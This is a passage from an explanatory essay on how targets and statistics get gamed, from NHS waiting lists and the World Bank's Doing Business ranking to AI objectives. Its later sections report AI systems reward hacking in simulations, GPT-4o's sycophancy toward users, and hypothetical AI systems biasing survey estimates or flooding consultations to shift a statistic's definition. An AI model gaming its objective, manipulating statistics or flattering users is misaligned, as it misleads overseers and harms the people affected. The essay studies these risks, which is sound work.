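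Propper and colleagues found evidence that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists in two ways to meet the targets. A hospital could suspend a patient who was supposedly not ready for treatment, and the time spent suspended did not count as waiting. It could also remove people from the list altogether. The study found no sign that this harmed patients' health.

Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso (2015) found in *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care* that some hospitals responded to the targets by treating all their patients faster, while others shortened the longest waits by making other patients wait longer.

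One target required hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes economists who estimated that the target reduced affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their death rate by 14 percent. Doctors also admitted more patients, at considerable cost. The economists found strong signs that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

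*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) gives a much darker account of the same system. Ambulance services were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some altered their records so that slower journeys appeared to meet the limit. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside emergency departments, because the four-hour limit on waiting started only when they went in. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met a target for new patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff linked these delays to at least 25 patients losing their sight over two years.

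Both accounts can be right. Bevan and Hood showed that people gamed several targets, but their cases cannot show whether the system did more harm than good. Bevan later co-wrote the study that found a benefit compared with Wales. Propper and colleagues could estimate the overall effect on waits, admissions and deaths, but those figures do not count patients who go blind because of a cancelled appointment.

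### What separated the better targets from the worse ones

The difference is partly due to who kept the records and who could contradict them. Washington's police wrote the only official account of what a thief had taken. In England, the government judged managers by waiting lists, but Propper and colleagues could use individual patients' records, which gave the date of the decision to admit them and the date they entered hospital. Patients also know how long they have waited. The English ambulance services show what could happen under the same government when the organisation being judged also recorded the time.

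Accurate records helped most when the thing measured was close to the goal. Patients value shorter waits in themselves, so a hospital that actually shortens them has done some good. A low COD reading is worth less in itself because it covers only one kind of pollution at one point on a river. Body counts were even further from the purpose of the war, and making them easier to verify did not change that.

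It also mattered whether anyone monitored the work that the target did not cover. English hospitals had doctors who cared about their emergency patients, and a rise in deaths would have been hard to hide. In Bristol, nobody counted late follow-up appointments in time to prevent the harm. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union kept watch.

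Campbell thought that using several imperfect indicators would reduce the problem, but acknowledged that another researcher, V. F. Ridgway, doubted it. The evidence here partly supports both views. Officials would have had a reason to reduce lead in China's rivers if there had been a target for it, and a count of late follow-up appointments might have saved some people's sight in Bristol. But somebody has to think of each indicator in advance, and every new target takes time and money from work that still has no target.

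## Who decides what is counted

Washington's police improved the crime figures by changing how they recorded individual thefts. The officials who oversee a statistical office can get a more convenient number without falsifying any record. They can choose who runs the office, what it counts, how it defines what it counts, and whether it publishes the result. Governments have done all of these openly, often with reasonable arguments.

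### A labour office changes hands

Massachusetts set up its Bureau of Statistics of Labor in 1869. The first directors, Henry Oliver and George McNeill, sympathised with workers and believed that employers paid less than labour was worth. They collected figures to prove this and to show how powerful interests kept workers poor. Property owners accused them of "incessantly forcing their facts to conform" to a theory. Cobb and Rixford accept that the two men lacked the methods to prove their case.

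The collapse of the Labor Reform party in 1872 led the governor to replace both directors. Carroll Wright, who took over in 1873, presented himself as a neutral technician who gathered facts and left theories alone. But he also argued in public that the facts would prevent labour agitation, which is why Cobb and Rixford call his objectivity a pretence.

Wright's 1878 count of the unemployed in Massachusetts shows how a careful official can still take a side. People were claiming that 200,000 or more were out of work in the state. Wright asked local officials to count only able-bodied men over 18 who really wanted a job, and they found fewer than 30,000. The count may have been accurate, but the state's textile mills employed many women and children, and his definition left out any who had lost their jobs.

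Putting off a definition until after the data are collected can make the data unusable. The 1930 census sorted people into seven categories of employment before anyone had decided what unemployment meant. Its designers hoped to add up the right categories once people agreed on a definition. But some categories contained both employed and unemployed people, so the country entered the Depression without a usable starting figure for unemployment.

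### Advisers the president never got

In 1885 Wright became the first US Commissioner of Labor, and his claim to neutrality still influenced American social statistics in 1967, when Senator Mondale first proposed a Council of Social Advisers. Mondale modeled it on the Council of Economic Advisers, which gave economists direct access to the president and a yearly report that politicians had to answer. A social version would have required presidents to account for poverty or ill health every year, even when the news was bad.

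Eleanor Sheldon thought such a council premature. Under her leadership, the Social Science Research Council set up a centre for social indicators that argued against even an annual social report. Her reasons were scientific, but the bills lapsed in 1973 and the administration still decided what to report. The president's budget office published the first volume of *Social Indicators* the following year.

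Denis Johnston, who oversaw the second and third volumes, recalled that the government had dropped the idea of a social report in favour of a more "factual" and "neutral" presentation. Cobb and Rixford think that officials under Nixon and then Carter knew that books of unexplained charts would have no political effect. Some of the surveys the movement inspired continued after the series ended, including one on whether Americans have been victims of crime.

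### The World Bank's ranking

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Bank staff sent questionnaires to local lawyers and accountants and scored the answers on measures such as the number of days it took to register a firm. Governments competed to move up, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted his country to reach the top 50.

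In 2017 a draft of the next edition put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the bank was asking its member governments for more capital, including China, its third-largest shareholder. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the bank's board, reported in September 2021 that the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had put pressure on the staff. The staff first tried changing the method, for example by adding Hong Kong's results to China's. They eventually changed some of the data behind three of the indicators, and China came out 78th again.

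WilmerHale also found that staff had altered data for the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan as the most improved country. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing, and the fund's board kept her in her job.

The bank learned of the changes when employees reported them internally in 2020. It suspended the ranking that August and abolished it in September 2021. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores countries separately on their regulations, their public services and how efficiently both work in practice, instead of giving each country one overall rank. This leaves less to gain from a small change to the data, because there is no overall rank for it to raise.

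### A jobs report

The federal office that Wright once headed grew into the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). On 1 August 2025 it estimated that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 (Newsday). President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. He accused her of manipulating the report but gave no evidence (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024, and JD Vance, now Trump's vice president, voted for her (Fortune 2025).

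Large revisions are not a sign of fraud. The BLS surveys well over 100,000 employers and government agencies each month, and many reply late. Statisticians estimate the missing answers, publish a first figure, and correct it as the late answers arrive. The commissioner does not see the figure until the statisticians have finished. There were good reasons to worry about accuracy, because fewer employers were replying than before the pandemic. In September 2025 the bureau estimated that it had overstated the number of jobs in March of that year by 911,000, but it found and published that error under its normal procedures.

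Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, then withdrew the nomination. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the BLS since 2015. Matsumoto told senators in June that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data, the Miami Herald reported. When Senator Angela Alsobrooks asked him whether the economy was booming, he replied, as Wright probably would have, that a commissioner should not be seen as "either a cheerleader or a critic of the economy". Senator Alsobrooks's office (2026) presented this answer as an evasion.

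A Senate committee approved Matsumoto 12 to 11 along party lines, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. The full Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026, but that vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of him.

No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a jobs figure before or after McEntarfer was fired as commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the firing did damage that is harder to measure. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency* (2026) gives the commissioner's term as four years, and McEntarfer served about a year and a half. Her successors know what may happen if they publish an unwelcome number, and the public can't be sure whether that knowledge affects what they publish.

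### The end of a hunger survey

The US Department of Agriculture had published a yearly report on household food security since the 1990s. Census interviewers asked tens of thousands of households questions such as whether their food had run out before they had money to buy more. The department counted a household as food insecure if it reported at least three such problems.

In September 2025 the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its annual reports on household food security, which it called "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous". It also objected that the survey questions were subjective. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the largest cuts in the history of the food stamp programme, and the survey would have been one of the main ways to see their effect. At the end of December 2025 the department published what was to be the last report, covering 2024.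 It found that 13.7 percent of households had been food insecure that year, compared with 13.5 percent the year before.

The complaint about subjectivity is partly right, since two families with the same food may answer differently. But the same questions had produced comparable figures for a quarter of a century, under presidents of both parties, and a bias that stayed constant would not have hidden a change from one year to the next.

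The two American disputes ended differently, perhaps partly because of who used the numbers. The Federal Reserve and investors rely on the jobs figures, and Fox Business' *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics* said many of them would likely be relieved that Trump had chosen an experienced official. The people the hunger survey described had much less influence.

### Governments negotiate what to put beside GDP

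A country has less control over a national statistic when other countries use it too. The UN published a standard system for measuring national income in 1947. James Watson writes in The Point that countries had to adopt it to receive American aid under the Marshall Plan. The Soviet Union's rival system counted goods but not services, so a haircut added to national income in Paris but not in Moscow. Each side had chosen definitions that suited the way it ran its economy.

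In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to look for measures to complement GDP, under Action 53 of the Pact for the Future, as United Nations University's *The UN Beyond GDP Intergovernmental Process* (2026) explains. They asked for a limited number of indicators that would be both "country-owned" and "universally applicable". These requirements conflict to some extent, because a country that owns an indicator may want to adapt it, which would make its figures harder to compare with other countries' figures.

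The UN secretary-general appointed the 14 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025, and the group presented its report on 7 May 2026. Many participants in its consultations had warned against politically sensitive or contested indicators. None of the 31 indicators the group chose measures free elections, press freedom or political imprisonment. The group does not attribute these omissions to the warnings. It argues that some abuses, such as torture, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics" and need other kinds of monitoring. That is fair, but an AI system told to improve those 31 numbers would have no direct reason to keep a critical newspaper open.

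The experts could not agree on a headline number to publish beside GDP, so they described two possibilities. The first starts with average household income and adjusts it up or down according to how equally income is distributed. The second also makes deductions where health or the environment falls short of a benchmark. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* urged the experts not to give up on a single index just because people dispute the methods. Bizikova and Adhikari found that the outside experts who responded to the report agreed on little except that GDP was not enough.

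Governments began their own talks on the day the report came out. An automatic transcript from the United Nations shows how much they differed:

- Russia wanted GDP to remain the main indicator and objected to subjective measures, which it feared others could use to deprive a country of finance.
- China gave priority to objective figures, called for the use of data from the UN and from governments, and wanted indicators of industrialisation and food security.
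- Pakistan asked why the experts had placed peace, human rights and respect for the planet above everything else. It also argued that countries that had contributed least to global emissions should not face limits on their development.
- A group of 19 middle-income countries wanted the new measures to affect who gets cheap loans. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not think this should be their main purpose.

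These positions fit the countries' interests. Middle-income countries often earn too much per person to qualify for the cheapest loans, and a broader measure could help them. Their self-interest doesn't make them wrong, since average income doesn't show how exposed a country is to hurricanes or debt. China's preference for official data is more worrying, because relying on such data would let governments supply the figures by which others judge them. The expert group wants universities and civil society to do their own analysis wherever governments may have a conflict of interest.

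The United States may also be an obstacle. In its *Explanation of vote* at the General Assembly's 2025 session, it rejected all references to the Sustainable Development Goals, from which the experts took nearly half their indicators. The vote was on disarmament resolutions, so it does not show how the United States will respond to these measures.

By late August 2026 the UN had received more than 160 written submissions. The September paper based on them still recorded three views on a headline number: some wanted none, some a few, and others a single index. The United Nations (2026) announced on 10 November that the talks were resuming, with Malaysia replacing Guyana as co-leader with Spain. Governments will discuss particular themes before they negotiate a General Assembly resolution, and as of early December they have not agreed on one. Some countries have started work without a resolution.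 Mexico, for example, has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

### When the statistic is the objective

A minister can ignore a statistic they think is misleading, but an AI system whose objective is that statistic will keep trying to move it, so whoever defines the statistic decides what the system tries to achieve. Suppose a region has 94,000 people in work and 6,000 looking for it. The unemployment rate is the share of these 100,000 people who are looking, or 6 percent. If the government narrows the definition of looking for work so that 1,500 of the unemployed no longer count, the rate falls to 4,500 ÷ 98,500, or about 4.6 percent, although nobody has found a job.

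The rate can mislead people who read it, but it would do more harm as the objective of an AI system running the region's job centres. Finding work for one of the 4,500 people who still count would lower the rate about 22 times as much as finding work for one of the 1,500 who don't, so the system would neglect the 1,500. The objective would even reward discouraging them from looking harder, because anyone who did would count as unemployed again and raise the rate.

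The more an AI system controls, the more there is to gain by changing its objective. *Doing Business* handed out no money, yet Chinese officials complained about their country's rank. At the UN, several governments care about the new indicators mainly because loans may depend on them. If an AI system allocated loans or hospital budgets by a statistic, a small change in its definition could move billions of dollars, and few voters would read the definition. Higher stakes would also bring more scrutiny, as they did for the jobs figures. But people can defend a statistic only if they know it affects them, and a family turned down for a loan may never learn which indicator led to the refusal.

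The system itself could also influence the statistics. The expert group considers AI-assisted data processing a promising way to fill gaps, provided that it follows the UN's principles for official statistics. Suppose 60 out of 100 firms answer a survey and have added 120 jobs in total, two each, and an AI system has to estimate the change at the other 40 firms. If it assumes they also added two jobs each, the total is 200 new jobs. If it assumes they resemble last year's late repliers, who lost one job each, the total is 80. Statisticians could defend either method. A system rewarded for job growth would have a reason to choose the first, and an inspector would find no false records.

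An AI system could also try to change how a statistic is defined. It could easily send a public consultation thousands of plausible submissions in favour of a definition that suits its objective, whereas the UN's consultation drew about 160. Any of this could happen without the system seeking power, as long as its objective depends on a statistic and it has some access to the people or software that produce it.

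### Would open formulas and open data solve this?

One reply is that statistical offices should publish their formulas and data so that anyone can check them, and this does catch some problems. In the 2018 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business*, India rose from 130th to 100th. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the rankings from published data, using the same method for every year, and found that changes in the bank's method, rather than reforms in India, explained most of the rise.

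The same edition contained the altered figures for China, and outsiders did not catch those. The formula was public and the bank applied it correctly, but to data that staff had changed. *Business Ready* also publishes its detailed data, to help outsiders catch such changes. This works better for laws, which anyone can look up, than for answers from individual firms or families, who may refuse to take part if strangers can identify them. A formula also helps people who want to manipulate a result. The bank's staff could work out in advance how far each possible change would move China in the ranking.

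Publishing a survey's methods and data does not ensure that a government will keep collecting the data either. The hunger survey's questions and scoring rules were public, and researchers could download the households' anonymous answers. They can still recalculate the 2024 figure from those answers, but they cannot work out how many families went hungry in 2026. Universities can run their own surveys, though few could afford to interview tens of thousands of households every year. An AI system whose objective was to reduce food insecurity would have to rely on an old figure or on whatever substitute its operators chose.

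Openness also does not protect the people who produce the figures. The BLS published its methods and corrected its estimates in public, and the president fired its commissioner the same day it issued one of those corrections.

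## What AI systems do when given a social outcome to maximise

There is no public record of a government telling an AI system to raise GDP or life expectancy and letting it act on its own. The evidence on what might happen comes from mathematical models, from simulations in which an AI system sets taxes, and from companies that ranked posts or trained chatbots to improve people's experience. Researchers can check a simulation's result against what the simulated people want, whereas the companies had to guess what real people wanted.

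### The goods that nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values many things and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person is always better off with more of each thing, but having more of any of them uses up limited resources. The robot keeps changing the world for as long as it can raise its score.

If the robot's changes eventually settle down, every good the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those goods slightly, use the freed resources for something the objective counts, and score higher.

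That does little harm if the lowest possible level is tolerable. A stronger theorem adds two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before. Second, at least one uncounted good must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. The person then ends up worse off than at the start, whatever method the robot uses, and there is no limit to how much worse.

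Suppose a town has a budget of 100 to divide between schools, clinics, housing and care for old people. The value of each is the natural logarithm of the amount spent on it. The town now spends 70 on care and 10 on each of the others. It tells an AI system to maximise the combined value of schools, clinics and housing, but forgets to mention care.

| Spent on care | Spent on each of the other three | AI system's score | Value to the town |
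|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 6.91 | 11.16 |
| 25 | 25 | 9.66 | 12.88 |
| 10 | 30 | 10.20 | 12.51 |
| 1 | 33 | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| 0.01 | 33.33 | 10.52 | 5.91 |

At first the score and the value to the town rise together, because the town had been spending too little on the other three. An official who checked the results when spending was equal would conclude that the objective was working well. After that, the score keeps rising while the value to the town falls. The last step in the table adds 0.03 to the score and lowers the value to the town by 4.58. Faster growth would not necessarily make up for this. If the system doubled the budget to 200 but left only 1 for care, the town would get a value of 12.58, less than it would get from an equal division of the original 100.

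### Where the theorem fails

If the law guaranteed at least 10 for care, the worst outcome would be 12.51, only about 3 percent below the best. The theorem also assumes that more of one good always leaves less for the others. In a real town, adults who cannot find care for their parents may stop working, so cutting care could shrink the budget. Protecting care would then help the system meet its objective, even though that objective leaves care out.

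One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the robot leave every good that its score doesn't count as it found it, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. This is hard because someone would have to specify everything the robot must not disturb, and the problem arose because nobody could list those things.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective so that it contains whatever matters most at the time. At the start, an extra unit spent on schools is worth seven times as much to the town as one spent on care, so leaving care out does no harm. Once spending is equal, the town has to stop the system or give it a new objective. This works in the model if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people review its objective, gives up uncounted goods only when that increases counted ones, and does not interfere with people's ability to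 change the objective. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

But the people reviewing the robot have to notice how care is changing. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this kind of checking to fall behind. In their theoretical model, more computing power makes measurable work cheaper to automate, while checking the results still takes human time. They predict that more and more AI output will satisfy the measures in use but go against what people intended.

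Employers have a similar problem, since no contract lists everything an employer wants. In the multitask model, the teacher kept teaching writing because she found it satisfying. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human contracts rely on an outside structure to fill their gaps, and propose research on AI systems that could use such a structure as people do. Modern language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and one might refuse to abandon the town's old people. The theorem does not apply to a system like that, because the system's goals include more than the counted goods. Whether it would keep those goals after long training on the town's score is a separate question.

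### Proxies that work until somebody optimises them

An objective that seemed to track the goal well can also fail. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the real goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. By their definition, a system trained to raise the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the real goal than the ordinary behaviour did.

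One test used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers. The goal was to keep total travel time low, and the proxy was average speed, which normally rises as journeys get shorter. The self-driving cars learned to block an on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramp stopped completely. Measured by travel time, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving.

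In a simulated pandemic, the system controlled lockdowns using a proxy that left out their political damage. It did about 2.4 times as badly as the ordinary policy. Another system gave insulin to simulated diabetics using a proxy that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. It did about eight times as badly.

Laidlaw and colleagues' solution is to subtract a penalty from the score when the system gets into situations that were rare under ordinary behaviour. They prove a guarantee that depends on the correlation *r* between proxy and goal, and on a number *D* that measures how far the system has moved away from ordinary behaviour. The real goal is certain to improve if

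gain in the proxy > √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)

with the gain measured in standard deviations. If the system confines itself to half of what people ordinarily did, in the same proportions, *D* is 1. If it confines itself to 1 percent of what they did, *D* is 99. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations when *D* is 1, and by more than 4.3 when *D* is 99. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp for good, so for a car that does, the correlation guarantees almost nothing.

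The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulations, but it also limited the benefits. The best version achieved about 84 percent of the possible improvement over ordinary behaviour in traffic and 86 percent in insulin treatment, but only 21 percent in the pandemic. (The possible improvement is how much a system improved when the researchers trained it directly on the real goal.) A system that has to stay close to what governments already do will avoid unfamiliar disasters, but it will also miss good policies that nobody has tried.

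These figures are probably better than a government could expect, because the researchers tried penalties of different strengths and reported the results for the one that did best on the real goal. A government could not choose a penalty that way, because it would see only the proxy.

### An AI system sets the taxes

Taxation makes a good test of AI planners because economists already have a formula to compare them with. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived one for the tax on an extra dollar of income, which Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give as:

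tax rate = (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *e* is how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep more or less of each dollar, and *a* is larger when few people earn much more than the income in question. Both are facts that economists can try to estimate. *G* is the weight society gives to extra income for people above that level, which is a value judgement. If *a* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.25, the best rate is 73 percent when *G* is 0 and 57 percent when *G* is 0.5.

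*The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the scores its actions receive, to set taxes in a simulated economy. Simulated workers learned how to do best for themselves under the current taxes, while a planner learned which tax rates gave society the best score once the workers had adapted. Training both at once is difficult because workers adjust to each new tax, and their adjustments change which tax is best.

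The planner's score was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 minus an adjusted Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, and productivity is total income. Suppose three workers earn 20, 30 and 50. Equality is then 0.7, and the score is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If the richest earns 20 more, total income rises to 120 but equality falls to 0.583, so the score is still 70. An extra dollar adds 2 points if it goes to the poorest worker, 1 if it goes to the middle one, and nothing if it goes to the richest, as long as their order stays the same. The formula therefore contains exchange rates between people, much as the HDI does between parts of life, even though it seems to balance two goals neutrally.

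The planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over the alternatives, including Saez's formula. It set a higher top rate and gave larger net subsidies to people on low incomes. The workers also learned to avoid tax, although nobody had programmed them to. For example, a tax might take 40 percent of the first 100 of yearly income and 20 percent of the rest. Someone who earns 100 in each of two years would pay 80 in total, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next would pay 60. The planner kept its advantage despite this avoidance, probably because it trained against workers who practised it.

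A later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), tested the method in a very simple economy where the best tax is already known from theory, and the planner found it. This is reassuring, but the more complex economies had no known best tax to compare with.

The 2020 researchers also tested their taxes on people recruited through MTurk, a website for small paid tasks. The AI-designed tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and productivity, so the advantage seen among simulated workers did not carry over. The AI-designed tax did better on another measure, which gives more weight to people with low incomes. The test was a game with small stakes, and participants made no major life decisions under the new tax, such as whether to move house or have children.

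Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning methods depend on accurate simulators and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure. In Rawat's own simulations, exact solutions generally matched or beat learned ones where economists could calculate them.

### Language models as workers and planners

Newer simulations use language models instead of agents that start out knowing nothing. In the *LLM Economist*, up to 100 simulated workers have ages, jobs and opinions based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and another copy of the language model proposes the tax rates.

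The model's taxes raised the welfare score by 93 percent compared with actual US federal tax rates. A tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 percent in the same test and also scored higher than the model's taxes in a simpler economy with three tax brackets, although the paper's opening summary describes the model's result as an improvement on Saez's approach. The researchers used the AI planner's solution as the starting point for tuning the Saez schedule, so the planner contributed to that schedule's results.

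In the test that produced the 93 percent figure, a language model predicted whether each simulated worker would be satisfied with the taxes, and a dissatisfied worker lost a fixed amount of welfare. Part of the gain may therefore have come from taxes that the model predicted the workers would like.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, though nobody had told them to exploit the minority, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less welfare. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good one took over and drifted under poor ones.

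Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, simulated 50 households over ten years and scored each tax system on equality multiplied by average wealth. Their AI planner scored highest in the long run, ahead of Saez's formula, US federal taxes and no taxes. Inflation was about 8 percent under the AI planner and lower under Saez's formula. If that 8 percent is a yearly rate, prices would more than double in ten years. Wang and colleagues call the rate healthy because it was stable, and inflation was worse with no taxes. But the score did not include inflation, so reducing it did not directly raise the planner's score. Unless the researchers adjusted wealth for rising prices, inflation would even have raised the score.

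### When working less counts as a gain

None of the scores based on equality and productivity gives any credit for free time. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, used a different objective for a planner that taxed income and assets. The planner maximised the total welfare of households, which depended on what they consumed and how much they worked:

welfare = ln(consumption) − hours^(1 + *z*) ÷ (1 + *z*)

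The number *z* sets how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant. If *z* is 1, a household that works 1 unit of time and consumes 1 unit of goods has a welfare of −0.50. If it works 20 percent less and consumes 10 percent less, its welfare rises to −0.43. A planner scored on output would count this change as a loss.

Welfare was higher under Evans and colleagues' planner than in an economy without taxes. Households worked less, earned higher wages, consumed more and saved less. Taxes on assets encouraged them to spend rather than save. Wealth was also more equal, although equality was not part of the objective. Working less and saving less both tend to reduce what an economy can produce, so a planner rewarded only for output would not have chosen this outcome.

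Households in the simulation dislike work because the researchers wrote that into the formula, so this result does not prove that real people should work less. A formula that gave people pride in their jobs might have led to the opposite policy. The researchers also compared their planner with no taxation, which is a low standard for a government to beat.

Some simulations do hide information from the planner. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made their planner infer people's skills and preferences from their behaviour, but still gave it the correct total of everyone's welfare as its score. The designer of a simulation knows the true welfare function because they wrote it, but nobody knows the true welfare function for a real society. Simulations can therefore show how well a planner pursues a given idea of welfare, and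 sometimes how people will try to get around its rules, but not whether that idea of welfare is right.

### Facebook's attempt to raise well-being

In late 2017 Facebook published a review of research on whether social media was good for people. It suggested that passively scrolling through posts could make people feel worse, while interacting with people they cared about could be good for them. Mark Zuckerberg then told his product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by the Partnership on AI, reconstructs how this became an objective. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users what content they had found most meaningful. It trained a model to predict meaningful interactions and used the predictions to help rank the posts everyone saw.

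Facebook had thus replaced well-being with meaningful interaction, then with answers to a survey, and finally with a computer's prediction. Each replacement was reasonable, but each could lose part of what Facebook originally wanted. The company did accept less use of its site, estimating that a related change to its videos cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day. Stray's main criticism is that Facebook never published an evaluation of whether people's well-being improved.

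Later reporting suggests that Facebook had another motive. Metz of CNN Business saw internal documents showing that users had been commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. The new metric gave points for these actions and took account of how the people involved knew each other. Counting comments does not distinguish conversations from quarrels. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5, a wedding photograph with 40 likes and two comments scores 50, while a political post with 5 likes and 30 furious comments scores 155.

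In 2018 the chief executive of BuzzFeed, a company that made articles and videos to spread on social media, complained to Facebook that a post which had people arguing about race did well, while pieces on animals and self-care struggled, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021). BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience and had its own reasons to object, but Facebook's researchers reached a similar conclusion. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2021) reports that internal memos described the feed as becoming "an angrier place", and that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage. If so, Facebook's ranking of posts had changed what people wrote as well as what they saw, much as Campbell's law predicts.

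Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. History is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook caused all of America's divisions, but a ranking rule can also make existing ones worse. The memos describe an angrier feed, which is not a measure of users' well-being. Without a published comparison between people who got the new ranking and people who did not, outsiders cannot tell how much harm or good it did.

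YouTube's experience was more encouraging. Between 2012 and 2016 it was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, but it also decided to suppress clickbait, videos whose misleading titles tempt people to click. Viewing fell at first but recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. YouTube later added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility", but it has not said exactly what they measure or how well they work.

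### The chatbot that agreed too much

A rating of a chatbot's answer works like a very short satisfaction survey. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

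One change in the update rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the ratings and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

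OpenAI's pre-launch tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The trial could hardly have caught the problem because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. An answer that pleased people for the wrong reasons would do well in both training and the trial.

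OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. It has since promised to block a launch over worrying behaviour even if the metrics are good. Its account is valuable because companies seldom explain such failures in detail, but OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The company changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

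### What an agreeable chatbot does to other relationships

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran the kind of comparison missing from the Facebook and OpenAI accounts. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. All three used a version of GPT-4o. Over three weeks, the people with chatbots were to have 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

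People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that feeling understood by the chatbot made human company seem worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group, the difference was 0.13 points.

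The effect is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow or fade. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, so ordinary use might have less effect. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The agreeable and neutral groups did not differ significantly on the main outcomes of feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility. The chatbots also did not differ in their effect on general mood.

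The researchers instructed the chatbot in the trial to agree, so the trial shows what an agreeable style can do but not that training on ratings produces one. OpenAI's experience is better evidence that it does. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The agreeable chatbot received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, but they more often said that it understood them best. A system rewarded for being chosen would therefore learn to agree, and letting users pick their own style would not prevent this.

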